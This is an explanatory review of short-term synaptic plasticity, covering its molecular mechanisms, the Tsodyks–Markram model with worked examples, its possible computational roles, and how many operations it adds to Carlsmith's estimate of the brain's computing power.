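# Short-term synaptic plasticity and estimates of the brain's computing power

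## What short-term synaptic plasticity is and how it works

In short-term synaptic plasticity, recent activity at a connection between two nerve cells temporarily changes the connection's strength, and the change fades within milliseconds to minutes. Some connections grow stronger when signals arrive in quick succession, others grow weaker, and many undergo both processes at once on different time scales.

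A neuron is a nerve cell that adds up electrical input from other neurons and fires a spike when the total passes a threshold. A spike is a voltage pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the neuron's output fibre. A synapse is the junction where that fibre meets another neuron. At most synapses, a narrow gap separates the two cells. The end of the fibre, called the presynaptic terminal, releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and produces a small electrical response in the receiving cell. The strength of a synapse is the size of the response to one spike.

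The simplest way to represent a synapse in a computer is as a static weight, a connection strength that stays the same from one spike to the next. Artificial neural networks usually use static weights after training. Applying one takes about one floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Some AI forecasters count the brain's operations to estimate roughly how much computing a machine would need to match human performance. Simulating a synapse whose strength changes from spike to spike takes additional operations, and the mechanism behind these changes determines what the simulation has to track.

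### One spike through a terminal

A spike that reaches the terminal opens calcium channels, and calcium ions flow in. At rest, the terminal contains calcium at about 100 nanomolar. Zucker and Regehr (2002), in their review *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity*, put the concentration next to an open channel at tens of micromolar or higher, hundreds of times the resting level. This brief, local surge triggers the release of neurotransmitter, which is held in small membrane packets called vesicles. Calcium binds to a protein on the vesicle's surface, most likely synaptotagmin 1, and the vesicle then fuses with the terminal's outer membrane and empties into the gap. Release rises with roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration, so doubling the calcium increases release about sixteenfold.

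Many spikes release no vesicles, and the chance that a spike makes a synapse release one, called the release probability, varies widely between synapses. Hundreds of vesicles typically cluster around each active zone, the patch of membrane where release takes place, but Fioravante and Regehr (2011), in *Short-term forms of presynaptic plasticity*, note that repeated stimulation readily releases fewer than 5% of them. Physiologists call these vesicles the readily releasable pool, and a larger reserve refills it. In one region of the hippocampus, the pool averages about ten vesicles per active zone.

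A spike leaves two changes in the terminal. Calcium spreads out from the channels within tens of milliseconds, leaving a residual level of up to about one micromolar that pumps gradually remove. The readily releasable pool also loses the vesicles that the spike released, and usually takes several seconds to recover. Residual calcium makes the next response larger, while the missing vesicles make it smaller. The balance depends largely on the initial release probability. Synapses that start with a high probability use up their vesicles and tend to weaken, while those that start with a low one tend to strengthen.

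The two effects also interact, because residual calcium can speed up the refilling. Zucker and Regehr describe experiments on the climbing fibre synapse in the cerebellum, where raised external calcium allowed significant recovery in under 100 milliseconds. Loading the terminal with EGTA, a chemical that binds residual calcium, eliminated the fast recovery without changing the initial release probability.

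### Four forms, by cause and duration

Physiologists distinguish three forms of strengthening and one of weakening. The durations below come from Zucker and Regehr and from Regehr's later review, *Short-Term Presynaptic Plasticity* (2012).

| Form | Effect | Main cause | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Stronger | Residual calcium from the last few spikes | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
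| Augmentation | Stronger | Residual calcium that pumps have yet to clear after a burst | About 5 to 10 seconds |
| Post-tetanic potentiation | Stronger | Calcium that lingers after a long burst, and its effects on vesicle supply | 30 seconds to several minutes |
| Depression | Weaker | Depletion of readily releasable vesicles | Seconds, or longer after sustained activity |

Facilitation is visible after a single spike: the second of two closely spaced responses can be up to five times the size of the first. During a train of spikes, responses at some synapses can grow to several dozen times their initial size. Augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation build up more slowly (a "tetanus" is a long, rapid burst of stimulation). Each spike adds only 1% to 15%, but the increases last long enough to accumulate, so a few hundred spikes can multiply the response.

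The strongest early evidence that calcium causes facilitation came from Bernard Katz and Ricardo Miledi in the 1960s. They kept nerve-muscle junctions in a calcium-free solution and supplied calcium locally from a pipette. When a first spike arrived without calcium, it released no transmitter and did not strengthen the response to the next spike. Later experiments showed that raising calcium inside the terminal produced larger responses, and that absorbing the calcium reduced facilitation.

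Zucker and Regehr show that residual calcium adds too little to the surge from the next spike to explain most of the strengthening. One micromolar of residual calcium increases a local surge of 20 micromolar by about 5%. Because release depends on roughly the fourth power of calcium concentration, it would rise by about 20%, yet synapses can strengthen tenfold. Residual calcium must therefore act on another target that responds to a micromolar or less.

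Augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation also depend on residual calcium, and differ mainly in how the terminal clears it. After a short burst, pumps in the outer membrane remove the calcium within seconds. A long burst loads the terminal with sodium, which slows one of these pumps, and fills the mitochondria with calcium that then leaks back out for minutes. How the residual calcium increases transmitter release is less clear. Earlier attempts to attribute post-tetanic potentiation to particular enzymes gave contradictory results. In *Munc13-1 couples DAG and Ca2+ signaling to dynamic vesicle priming* (2026), Ranjan, Lin and colleagues traced much of it to Munc13-1, a protein that readies docked vesicles for release. In mice, a mutation that stopped the protein from binding a signalling lipid strongly reduced the potentiation.

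The standard account of depression is that each spike depletes the vesicles available for the next. If a terminal holds S releasable vesicles and a spike releases a fraction F of them, S(1 − F) remain for the next spike. The second response is then 1 − F times the first, or half the first when F is 0.5. This account implies that synapses that release less on the first spike should also weaken less, and many do.

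Depletion explains only part of short-term depression. Zucker and Regehr list synapses in crayfish, locusts, goldfish and rats where depression hardly depends on how much transmitter the first spike released. Fioravante and Regehr describe release sites that stay unusable for seconds after a vesicle fuses, and calcium channels that admit less calcium with use. Receptors on the receiving neuron can also become temporarily unresponsive, although this appears to matter at relatively few synapses.

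In *Synaptic vesicle undocking induces low-frequency depression*, Silva, Trigo and colleagues (2026) counted the vesicles released at single active zones in the mouse cerebellum. The second of two spikes released more vesicles than the first when they came within 100 milliseconds of each other, but fewer when they were 800 milliseconds or more apart. A train of two spikes a second reduced release to about 70%, whether or not the earlier spikes had used up any vesicles, and a rapid burst restored normal release from its second spike onward. They propose another mechanism to explain these results, in which vesicles leave their docked position some hundreds of milliseconds after a spike and fresh calcium returns them within a couple of milliseconds. Most of these recordings used more external calcium than the brain normally has. Nearer to natural levels, the same weakening appeared only at a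 slower rate, one spike every two seconds.

All four forms differ from long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synaptic strength that most neuroscientists regard as the basis of learning. *Synaptic computation* (Abbott and Regehr, 2004) links long-term changes to memory and short-term changes to computation. Short-term changes also need no lasting alteration to the synapse. Once activity stops, calcium levels fall, the vesicle supply recovers, and the synapse returns to its earlier strength.

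### The calcium sensor for facilitation

Researchers took a long time to identify the sensor that residual calcium acts on. In 2002 Zucker and Regehr named one good candidate, synaptotagmin 7, a relative of synaptotagmin 1 that binds calcium more tightly. Nine years later Fioravante and Regehr still could not name a confirmed sensor.

Jackman, Turecek and colleagues (2016), in *The calcium sensor synaptotagmin 7 is required for synaptic facilitation*, tested the role of synaptotagmin 7 in mice that lacked it. They recorded from four kinds of facilitating synapse in brain slices. In normal mice, the second of two closely spaced stimuli released about twice as much neurotransmitter as the first. In mice without the protein, this increase disappeared at all four kinds of synapse. Longer trains of stimuli strengthened normal synapses up to tenfold but had no such effect in the altered mice, except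 at one type of synapse in the hippocampus, where spikes widen with use and let in more calcium.

A missing gene can reduce facilitation indirectly, for instance by raising the initial release probability so that vesicles run out sooner. The team therefore checked for indirect effects at one of the four synapses. Residual calcium rose and fell as usual, and the initial release probability was unchanged. They then used a virus to put the protein back into some neurons, along with a light-sensitive channel that let them fire only those neurons. Responses to light facilitated, while responses to electrical stimulation, which also fired untreated fibres, did not. A version of the protein with a disabled calcium-binding site failed to restore facilitation. These results are strong evidence that synaptotagmin 7 acts as the sensor at these synapses.

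Researchers are less sure what the protein does after it binds calcium. Jackman and colleagues favoured the idea that it directly raises the probability that a vesicle fuses. *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that in the rat prefrontal cortex, vesicles in position already fuse more than 80% of the time, so that probability can't rise much. But only about 30% of release sites there hold a ready vesicle at rest, and that share rose to as much as 60% during facilitation. Reducing synaptotagmin 7 abolished the effect. These results fit with *Synaptotagmin 7 functions as a Ca2+-sensor for synaptic vesicle replenishment* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2014), which found that the protein helps to restock vesicles. *Synaptotagmin-7 Enhances Facilitation of Cav2.1 Calcium Channels* (Djillani, Bazinet and Catterall,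 2022) found that the protein also binds to a calcium channel and increases the channel's own strengthening with use, which may be another way it contributes to facilitation.

Not every synapse needs synaptotagmin 7 to facilitate. *Drosophila Synaptotagmin 7 negatively regulates synaptic vesicle release and replenishment* (2020) reports that facilitation stays robust in fruit flies without the protein. When initial release was matched between normal and mutant flies, the ratio of the second response to the first was only 31% lower in the mutants at an interval of 10 milliseconds and 22% lower at 50 milliseconds. Some neocortical synapses in mammals facilitate by a different mechanism, in which large amounts of another protein in the terminal capture much of the first spike's calcium. Once that protein is full, more of the next spike's calcium reaches the release sites.

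### The Tsodyks–Markram model

A simulation can reproduce much of this behaviour without representing any of the molecules. *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses* (Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram, 1998) describes a synapse with two changing quantities, R and u. R is the fraction of the synapse's resources that is available, and u is the fraction of those available resources that a spike uses. R corresponds roughly to the stock of releasable vesicles, and u to release probability.

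The model also has four constants. A is the response the synapse would give if it used all its resources at once, and is the closest thing in the model to a static weight. U is the value of u at the first spike after a long rest, and also determines how much each later spike adds to u. The time constant τ_f determines how fast facilitation fades, and τ_d determines how fast the synapse recovers from depression.

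When a spike arrives, three things happen in order:

1. u rises by U(1 − u).
2. The receiving cell gets a response of A·u·R.
3. R falls by u·R.

Between spikes, u decays towards 0 and R recovers towards 1:

- du/dt = −u/τ_f, so after an interval Δt, u has become u·exp(−Δt/τ_f)
- dR/dt = (1 − R)/τ_d, so after the same interval, R has become 1 − (1 − R)·exp(−Δt/τ_d)

The original version also has an active state, in which resources spend a few milliseconds before they begin to recover. The form above omits this state because recovery takes much longer. The same model can also be written in other ways. In the documentation for the simulator Brian, *Short-term plasticity*, for example, u relaxes to U instead of 0 and rises after the response instead of before it. This version gives the same responses as the form above.

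Suppose a depressing synapse receives 20 spikes a second, one every 50 milliseconds, with U at 0.5 and τ_d at 800 milliseconds, the values Tsodyks and colleagues used for their depressing example. With no facilitation, u falls back to 0 before each spike, so every spike uses half of what is available. R is 1 at the first spike, which produces a response of 0.50A and leaves R at 0.50. Over the next 50 milliseconds, the missing half shrinks only to exp(−50/800), or about 0.94, of its size, so R recovers to just 0.53 and the second response is 0.27A. At the third spike, R is only 0.31 and the response is 0.15A.

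A facilitating synapse might have U = 0.1, τ_f = 1000 milliseconds and τ_d = 100 milliseconds. These are round numbers for illustration; the facilitating synapse in the 1998 paper had a U of 0.03. The first spike raises u to 0.10, produces a response of 0.10A and leaves R at 0.90. Over the next 50 milliseconds, u falls only to 0.095, while R recovers to 0.94. The second spike raises u to 0.19, and the response is 0.17A. The third raises u to 0.26, and with R at 0.86 the response is 0.22A.

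| Response, as a fraction of A | Spike 1 | Spike 2 | Spike 3 | Spike 4 | Spike 5 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressing synapse | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Facilitating synapse | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

During a regular spike train at rate r, u and R settle to values that repeat from one spike to the next. Solving for these values gives u = U/[1 − (1 − U)·exp(−1/(r·τ_f))] at each spike and R = (1 − d)/[1 − (1 − u)·d] just before each spike, where d = exp(−1/(r·τ_d)). For the depressing synapse, u equals U.

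If the spike train stops for a second, the next spike produces a response of 0.36A at the depressing synapse, about six times its settled response. At the facilitating synapse, the response is about 0.33A, almost the same as before the pause and more than three times its response after a long rest.

Facilitation also causes depression, because a higher u uses up R faster. At 100 spikes a second, the facilitating synapse's response settles at about 0.09A, below its first response. Tsodyks and colleagues found that the model matched this kind of rise and fall well in recordings from one connection between a pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory cell of the cortex) and an inhibitory neuron.

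### What the model leaves out

u and R describe averages, but a real terminal releases a whole number of vesicles, which can be zero. *Estimates of quantal synaptic parameters* (2025) cites measurements at a small cerebellar synapse with about three release sites, each with a release probability of about 0.25. If the sites act independently, 42% of spikes release nothing (0.75 cubed), and the rest release one, two or three vesicles. The model would give the average, 0.75 of a vesicle, for every spike that arrives at a rested synapse. A simulation has to add random draws if it needs to reproduce this variability.

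A single R also lumps together vesicles in different states of readiness. In *Number and relative abundance of synaptic vesicles in functionally distinct priming states*, Lin, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the auditory brainstem. They could explain differences between individual synapses by the number of vesicles in each state, with the same fusion probability throughout. With suitable constants, the Tsodyks–Markram model can facilitate at short intervals and depress at long ones, as the synapses studied by Silva and colleagues did. But because the model has only one pool of vesicles, the depression would come from a low R, and R would still be low at the second spike of a rapid burst, when the real synapses had already recovered.

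Because τ_d is fixed, the model omits the faster refilling that residual calcium can cause. It also has no term for augmentation or post-tetanic potentiation. *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity* (Hennig, 2013) reviews versions that add slower processes, such as the gradual inactivation of calcium channels and feedback from receptors on the terminal itself.

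## What changing synapses can compute that fixed weights cannot

Even with these omissions, the Tsodyks–Markram model shows how a synapse's recent activity changes its effect. At the depressing synapse in the earlier example, the responses to three spikes 50 milliseconds apart add up to 0.92A, where A is the synapse's largest possible response. If the spikes arrive many seconds apart, the synapse recovers between them and the total is 1.5A. A fixed weight would give the same total in both cases.

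A network with fixed weights can reproduce the difference if it has some other way to store past activity. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace this point to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed replacing changing synapses with loops of fixed connections that could simulate their effect. To imitate the depressing synapse, a computer program needs only one extra stored number, R, and a rule for updating it. Changing synapses therefore don't extend what a network can compute in principle.

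Changing synapses may let a network do some computations with fewer neurons. A thousand neurons that all connect to each other have about a million synapses, so a network that stores one changing number in each synapse can hold a thousand times as much recent information as one that stores a number in each neuron. The advantage shrinks if all of a neuron's output synapses behave alike, because they then hold identical values of u and R. Only experiments can show whether animals rely on this in their behaviour.

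### Filtering and gain control

A changing synapse transmits some firing rates better than others. In the cerebellum, climbing fibre synapses respond most strongly to the first spikes after a pause, while parallel fibre synapses grow stronger during fast bursts. Other synapses transmit a middle range best. The facilitating synapse described earlier, for example, has a settled response of 0.15A at one spike a second, 0.41A at 10 and 0.09A at 100. Chemical signals that lower the release probability can change which rates a synapse transmits best, without any rewiring.

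In 1997 Larry Abbott and colleagues proposed that depression also controls gain, meaning how strongly a neuron responds to a given change in its input. Cortical neurons receive thousands of inputs that fire at rates from about 1 to 100 spikes a second. With fixed weights, a small proportional change in a fast input can mask a large proportional change in a slow one.

The depressing synapse shows how this could work. Its drive is the response to each spike divided by the time since the previous spike. When the input fires 20 times a second, the drive settles at 1.14A per second. Doubling the input to 40 spikes a second raises the settled drive to only 1.19A per second, an increase of about 4.5%. No steady rate can push it above 1.25A per second (A divided by τ_d), because the synapse can't use resources faster than it recovers them. But when the rate changes, the drive jumps briefly before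 settling.

| Change in input (spikes per second) | Static weight, lasting change | Depressing synapse, first jump | Depressing synapse, lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | +100% | +52% | +9% |
| 20 to 30 | +50% | +26% | +3% |
| 20 to 40 | +100% | +51% | +4.5% |

When the firing rate rises by 10 spikes a second, the jump in the receiving neuron's input is twice as large from a baseline of 10 as from a baseline of 20. Doubling the rate causes about the same jump from either baseline. The receiving neuron therefore gets a signal that reflects proportional change, which is roughly how people judge differences in brightness or loudness, but it loses most of the information about the steady rate.

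Some of the best evidence that depression does this in a living brain comes from experiments on rats' whiskers. When experimenters moved a whisker four times a second, neurons in the matching part of the cortex fired only during the first second or so. Recordings from inside these neurons showed that this adaptation came from depression at the synapses that bring touch signals into the cortex. *Spatially local inhibition and synaptic plasticity together enable dynamic, context-dependent integration* describes synapses in the retina that release transmitter continuously and so stay weak. A patterned image suppresses the release, which lets the vesicle supply recover, so a switch to a uniform image then produces a large response.

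Other evidence comes more from models. *Short-term depression shapes information transmission in a constitutively active GABAergic synapse* simulated an inhibitory connection in the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in movement. Without short-term depression, the effect of a brief change in firing rate depended on the baseline rate. Depression nearly removed this dependence, leaving only small differences at baselines below 45 spikes a second.

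Other mechanisms can also control gain. *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex* found that neurons respond less strongly when recent sounds have varied more in level, and that they adjust within about 90 to 160 milliseconds. Synaptic depression can act that quickly, but the study did not identify the mechanism. Gain also depended on sounds outside the range that a neuron responds to, which depression at the neuron's own active inputs would not easily explain. Results from brain slices may also not carry over exactly to living animals. *Synaptic depression and slow oscillatory activity in a biophysical network model* cites reports of depression in both slices and living animals, and of differences between the two. One possible reason is that the living cortex is never silent, so its synapses may already be partly depressed when a stimulus arrives.

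### Different signals from one axon

A neuron sends the same spikes down every branch of its axon, or output fibre, but its synapses can turn them into different signals. In 1998 Henry Markram and colleagues showed that synapses from a single pyramidal neuron can facilitate onto one type of target cell and depress onto another.

The blog post *Short term plasticity, spikes, and sparseness* gives the example of two types of inhibitory neuron in the cortex. Synapses from pyramidal neurons onto parvalbumin (PV) cells strongly depress, and in brain slices a single pyramidal neuron almost never makes a PV cell fire. Synapses from pyramidal neurons onto somatostatin (SST) cells strongly facilitate. The first spike usually has no effect, but a rapid burst from one pyramidal neuron is often enough to make an SST cell fire. An SST cell can therefore distinguish between ten spikes from one neuron and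 one spike from each of ten neurons. With static weights of equal size, the two patterns would deliver the same total input.

The post also describes a model by Luiz Tauffer and Arvind Kumar, in which 10,000 neurons send input to one cell and a stimulus adds a fixed number of spikes. With facilitating synapses, the extra spikes had over 50% more effect when concentrated in 64 of the neurons than when spread across all of them. With depressing synapses, they had the most effect when spread out.

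The type of target cell does not determine the form of plasticity everywhere. In the upper layers of the rat prefrontal cortex, Shin and colleagues found that synapses onto fast-spiking inhibitory neurons, a group that largely overlaps with PV cells, also facilitate, though less than synapses between pyramidal neurons.

### Memory held in synapses

Working memory holds information for a few seconds, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. The traditional explanation is persistent firing, in which neurons that represent the item keep exciting one another after the stimulus has gone. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that facilitated synapses could hold the item instead:

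1. A stimulus makes a group of strongly connected neurons fire, which raises u at the synapses between them.
2. The neurons fall silent, but u takes a second or more to fade.
3. A weak signal then reaches the whole network. Only the group with facilitated synapses responds strongly enough to become active again, which restores the memory and renews the facilitation.

The facilitating synapse in the earlier example could support the second step, because a one-second pause barely weakens its response. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) found in simulations that the state of the synapses at a single moment during the silent period is enough to predict whether the activity will return. A silent memory would also use less energy than one maintained by constant firing.

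One objection is that facilitation usually fades too soon. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model* (Nakamura and Katori, 2026) gives its usual time constant in the cortex as 10 to 100 milliseconds, and about a second at some synapses. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, less than 0.01% of the facilitation remains after one second. Even with a time constant of one second, less than 1% remains after five seconds, so the network would have to refresh the memory repeatedly. Augmentation lasts longer, and experimenters have measured it in the rat prefrontal cortex over seconds to tens of seconds.

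The proposal also requires facilitation at the synapses between pyramidal neurons. Most studies of these synapses have been done in layer 5 of the cortex, where the synapses depress. Shin and colleagues found facilitating synapses in layer 2/3, whose responses roughly doubled during a train of spikes and stayed larger for several seconds.

Facilitation also can't form new associations. It depends only on the sending neuron's activity, so it can mark a group of neurons that earlier learning has linked, but can't link neurons itself. A newly discovered process might form such associations. When a receiving neuron's contact point swells, it presses on the presynaptic terminal and raises the release probability. In *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity*, Shimizu and Toyoizumi (2026) derived a learning rule that would let a network use this process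 to encode stimuli efficiently. The rule gives most weight to a sending neuron's activity at the start of a stimulus. Networks shaped by this rule built up activity gradually during a stimulus and could replay sequences in reverse after it ended. But the process takes minutes to start and can last for hours, so much of it falls outside the usual definition of short-term plasticity.

### Tests in animals

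To show that an animal uses short-term plasticity, an experiment has to remove the plasticity and leave everything else intact. The best method so far is to remove synaptotagmin 7, the calcium sensor that many synapses need to facilitate.

In *Mice with impaired synaptic facilitation exhibit deficits in cognitive flexibility* (2026), Le Moing, Bowman and colleagues trained mice without the protein to earn rewards. The mice learned stable rules as well as normal mice did, but when the rules changed, they persisted with responses that were no longer rewarded and took longer to apply the new rule to every type of trial. A statistical model showed that recent trials influenced their choices less than they influenced those of normal mice. Differences in motivation or memory did not explain the results.

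This is some of the most direct evidence that facilitation matters for behaviour, but facilitation fades within hundreds of milliseconds, while trials in such tasks are usually seconds apart. Augmentation could last from one trial to the next, and Shin and colleagues found that it also disappears when neurons lack synaptotagmin 7.

Shin and colleagues targeted a smaller part of the brain, reducing the protein only in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons of the rat prefrontal cortex. They then taught the rats that a tone predicted a shock after a silent gap. During training, treated and untreated rats froze about equally often. The next day, the treated rats froze much less than the untreated rats when they heard the tone, although they moved around normally and showed no extra anxiety in other tests. Their prefrontal neurons also contained less c-Fos, a protein that marks recent activity.

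These results fit the idea that facilitated synapses hold the memory of the tone until the shock arrives. They don't rule out persistent firing, because facilitation could also help neurons keep firing. The treatment began before birth, so the circuits may have developed differently. Treated synapses also took 5 seconds to recover from a short burst, instead of about 100 milliseconds.

Removing synaptotagmin 7 can also change synapses that mainly depress. *Synaptotagmin 7 Sculpts Short-Term Plasticity at a High Probability Synapse* examined one such synapse in the mouse cortex. When two responses were 10 milliseconds apart, the second was 1.33 times the first in normal mice but only 0.78 times the first in mice without the protein. *Synaptotagmin 7 switches short-term synaptic plasticity from depression to facilitation* (Fujii, Sakurai and colleagues, 2021) found that losing the protein turned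 facilitation into depression at nerve-muscle junctions in fly embryos by changing the initial release probability. *Drosophila Synaptotagmin 7 negatively regulates synaptic vesicle release and replenishment* reports that mutant flies released three times as much transmitter in response to a single spike. A behavioural change in an animal without the protein may therefore come from altered depression or baseline strength. Experiments removing the protein both throughout the body and locally make a role for facilitation likely, but they don't establish which computation facilitation performs.

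### Artificial networks with changing synapses

Artificial networks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can add or remove changing synapses. In an early example, *Optimality of short-term synaptic plasticity in modelling certain dynamic environments* (2020) trained a small spiking network on unlabelled still images. The network then recognised changing images better than conventional deep networks trained on the changing images themselves.

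The STP Neuron followed two years later, in *Short-Term Plasticity Neurons Learning to Learn and Forget* (Garcia Rodriguez, Guo and Moraitis, 2022). Each connection's strength is a trained weight, which stays fixed during use, plus a short-term part. At every step, the short-term part loses a fraction of its value and gains an amount proportional to the product of the activity on both sides of the connection. Training sets the rates of gain and loss separately for each connection. Ordinary facilitation and depression depend mainly on the sending side, so this mechanism is more powerful than those most real synapses are known to have.

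The team compared it with a simple recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other, and with an LSTM, a recurrent network that controls what it stores and forgets. The tasks were to recall pairs of items, find a reward in a maze, play the video game Pong and balance a pole.

| Task and measure | STP Neuron | LSTM | Simple recurrent network | Best other network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
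| Paired recall, % correct | 98.6 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| Maze, reward | 132.7 | 119.8 | 97.9 | 112.2 |
| Pong, winning margin (maximum 21) | 20.7 | 18.0 | – | – |
| Pole balancing, steps (maximum 1,000) | 985 | 23 | 143 | 702 |

The advantage of changing synapses is large in paired recall and modest in the maze and Pong. Pole balancing is a weak test of memory, because the current position and speed are all the network needs. A network with no memory lasted 702 steps, so the LSTM probably scored only 23 because its training failed. Each result comes from only two to five training runs.

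Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues gave the networks equal numbers of trained parameters, but this leaves them with very different amounts of state, the information a network carries from one step to the next. For example, a layer of 100 STP neurons that receives 50 inputs and feeds back into itself has 15,000 connections. Each connection has one changing value and three trained parameters, for a total of 45,000 parameters. An LSTM with the same number of parameters has about 84 units and stores only 168 changing values, roughly a ninetieth as many. Despite this difference, the two need similar numbers of operations per step, by a rough count.

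More recent work is more biologically realistic. Nakamura and Katori used the Tsodyks–Markram model in 100 randomly connected networks and compared each one with a copy that had fixed connections. Each network received the location of a goal on a small grid and, after a one-second delay, had to move towards it step by step. With random noise in the neurons, the changing synapses raised the success rate from 49.5% to 89.2%. Without noise, they raised it from 75.8% to 91.8%.

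Two controls help explain the gain. Strengthening the fixed connections to match the average strength of the changing ones did not help: success under noise was only 36.6%. When the researchers reset every synapse to its resting state as the goal disappeared, success fell only slightly, to 86.0%. The reset should have erased any goal stored only in the synapses, so the neurons' own activity must have carried it. Even in the networks with fixed synapses, a simple decoder could identify the goal during the delay in 98.6% of cases. The changing synapses seem to have kept that information usable for later moves.

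This comparison also gives the networks with changing synapses an advantage. Each of their neurons had two extra stored values, and the researchers chose the synaptic time constants from a range that had worked well in an earlier search. They did not tune the fixed networks separately, and they trained only the output connections. A fully trained recurrent network with fixed weights and as many stored values might do just as well.

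In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), a robot's control network uses the same synapse model with a recovery time of 500 milliseconds. At this setting, depression dominates and serves only to keep the network from firing too much.

Language models provide the best evidence on whether state or the synapse itself matters more. Some of them use "fast weights", a grid of connection strengths that changes with every word while the trained weights stay fixed. Irie and Gershman show that one basic version gives exactly the same outputs as a transformer, the standard design for language models, with softmax removed. Softmax is the step that lets a model focus sharply on a few earlier words. The same computation can therefore be described as changing synapses or as fixed weights with a separate memory. The grid can also be rewritten as one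 long list of values, like the state of an ordinary recurrent network.

The size of a fast-weight model's state limits how much it can recall. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) argues that better update rules improve how a model manages its grid, but only a larger state raises its capacity. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested several designs on artificial recall tasks and found that the number of items recalled grew with state size in a similar way across designs. These models still recall less from text than standard transformers, which have fixed weights but store more as the text gets longer. Part of the gap came from training, and the researchers narrowed it without changing the design. Much of the STP Neuron's advantage would therefore probably disappear against a well-trained static-weight network with equal state and compute,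 although neither Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues nor Nakamura and Katori ran that comparison.

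## How many operations short-term plasticity adds to a brain estimate

An estimate built up from the brain's own parts has to allow for short-term changes in synapses, even if fixed weights and extra memory could do the same job. Joseph Carlsmith made one such estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task that a human brain can perform.

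His mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. The total should be sufficient but is not a minimum, because a program that works differently from the brain might need less.

### The estimate

Carlsmith counts "spikes through synapses", meaning each arrival of a spike at a synapse. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. Many earlier estimates used higher rates, some up to 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith prefers lower rates mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation he cites, if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

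He then estimates 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse. One FLOP is enough to add a static weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure covers the response's rise and fall over time, with some room for complications. Multiplying the two ranges gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gives a separate estimate, also 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, for computing when each neuron fires. Computation in the dendrites, the neuron's branching input fibres, is a larger source of uncertainty in that estimate than anything in short-term plasticity. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough overall, and describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

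### Short-term plasticity as a kind of learning

Carlsmith divides his estimate of the brain's computing power into standard signalling between neurons, learning, and other signalling mechanisms. He puts short-term plasticity under learning, along with lasting changes in synaptic strength and the growth of new synapses and neurons. His best guess is that these learning processes together fit within another 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which leaves his overall range unchanged.

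Within that budget, he writes that 1 to 10 FLOPs would cover "various estimates for short-term synaptic plasticity and Hebbian plasticity". Hebbian plasticity is lasting change that depends on activity on both sides of the synapse. His table of learning models tentatively estimates 3 to 5 FLOPs per update for Hebbian rules, but has no row for short-term plasticity. In an appendix he guesses that short-term plasticity needs "at least a few FLOPs" per spike. He adds that the total can then stay below 1e15 FLOP/s only with fewer than about 3e14 spikes through synapses per second, which implies about three FLOPs per spike.

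Carlsmith expects learning to take little computation mainly because much of it is slow. Adult brains gain at most hundreds of new neurons a day, for example, and mice in one study replaced only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines (the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses) in two weeks. At that pace, even an update that required many operations would add little to the estimate. This argument doesn't apply to short-term plasticity, which changes a synapse at every spike. Carlsmith acknowledges in a note that short-term plasticity is fairly fast and may support working memory. But his low estimate for learning as a whole is still less than one FLOP per spike, because the processes may be slow.

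Carlsmith also argues from energy use that learning might less than double the number of operations, because standard signalling accounts for more than half of the energy used in the neocortex. This is weak evidence about short-term plasticity, which comes from leftover calcium and missing vesicles. Both are by-products of sending a signal, but a computer has to calculate their effects. Carlsmith warns that a process can use little energy and still take many FLOPs to model.

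### What the experts told him

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, expects a small number of FLOPs per spike to capture synaptic plasticity in general, though he thinks short-term plasticity is very important. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador*, it is his favourite candidate for the mechanism behind persistent memory, and he considers its neglect in artificial networks a historical fluke. His rough overall estimate is 1e13 FLOP/s, based on 1e10 neurons in the cortex with 1,000 connections each and one spike a second.

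When Carlsmith asked about the one-FLOP model, Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, pointed out that a synapse's probability of release depends on its recent spikes. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* reports that he didn't know how many FLOPs this would add, but thought it might not be many, because a synapse probably stores very little state. He considered 1 to 100 low-precision FLOPs per spike about right.

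In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards*, Richards, of McGill University, considered it reasonable to allow roughly one FLOP per spike, plus an order of magnitude for learning. His reasoning concerns how the brain acquires new skills, so it provides little evidence about short-term changes. He also noted that postsynaptic molecular machinery could in principle add many orders of magnitude to the estimate, though its main function may be to keep one weight stable.

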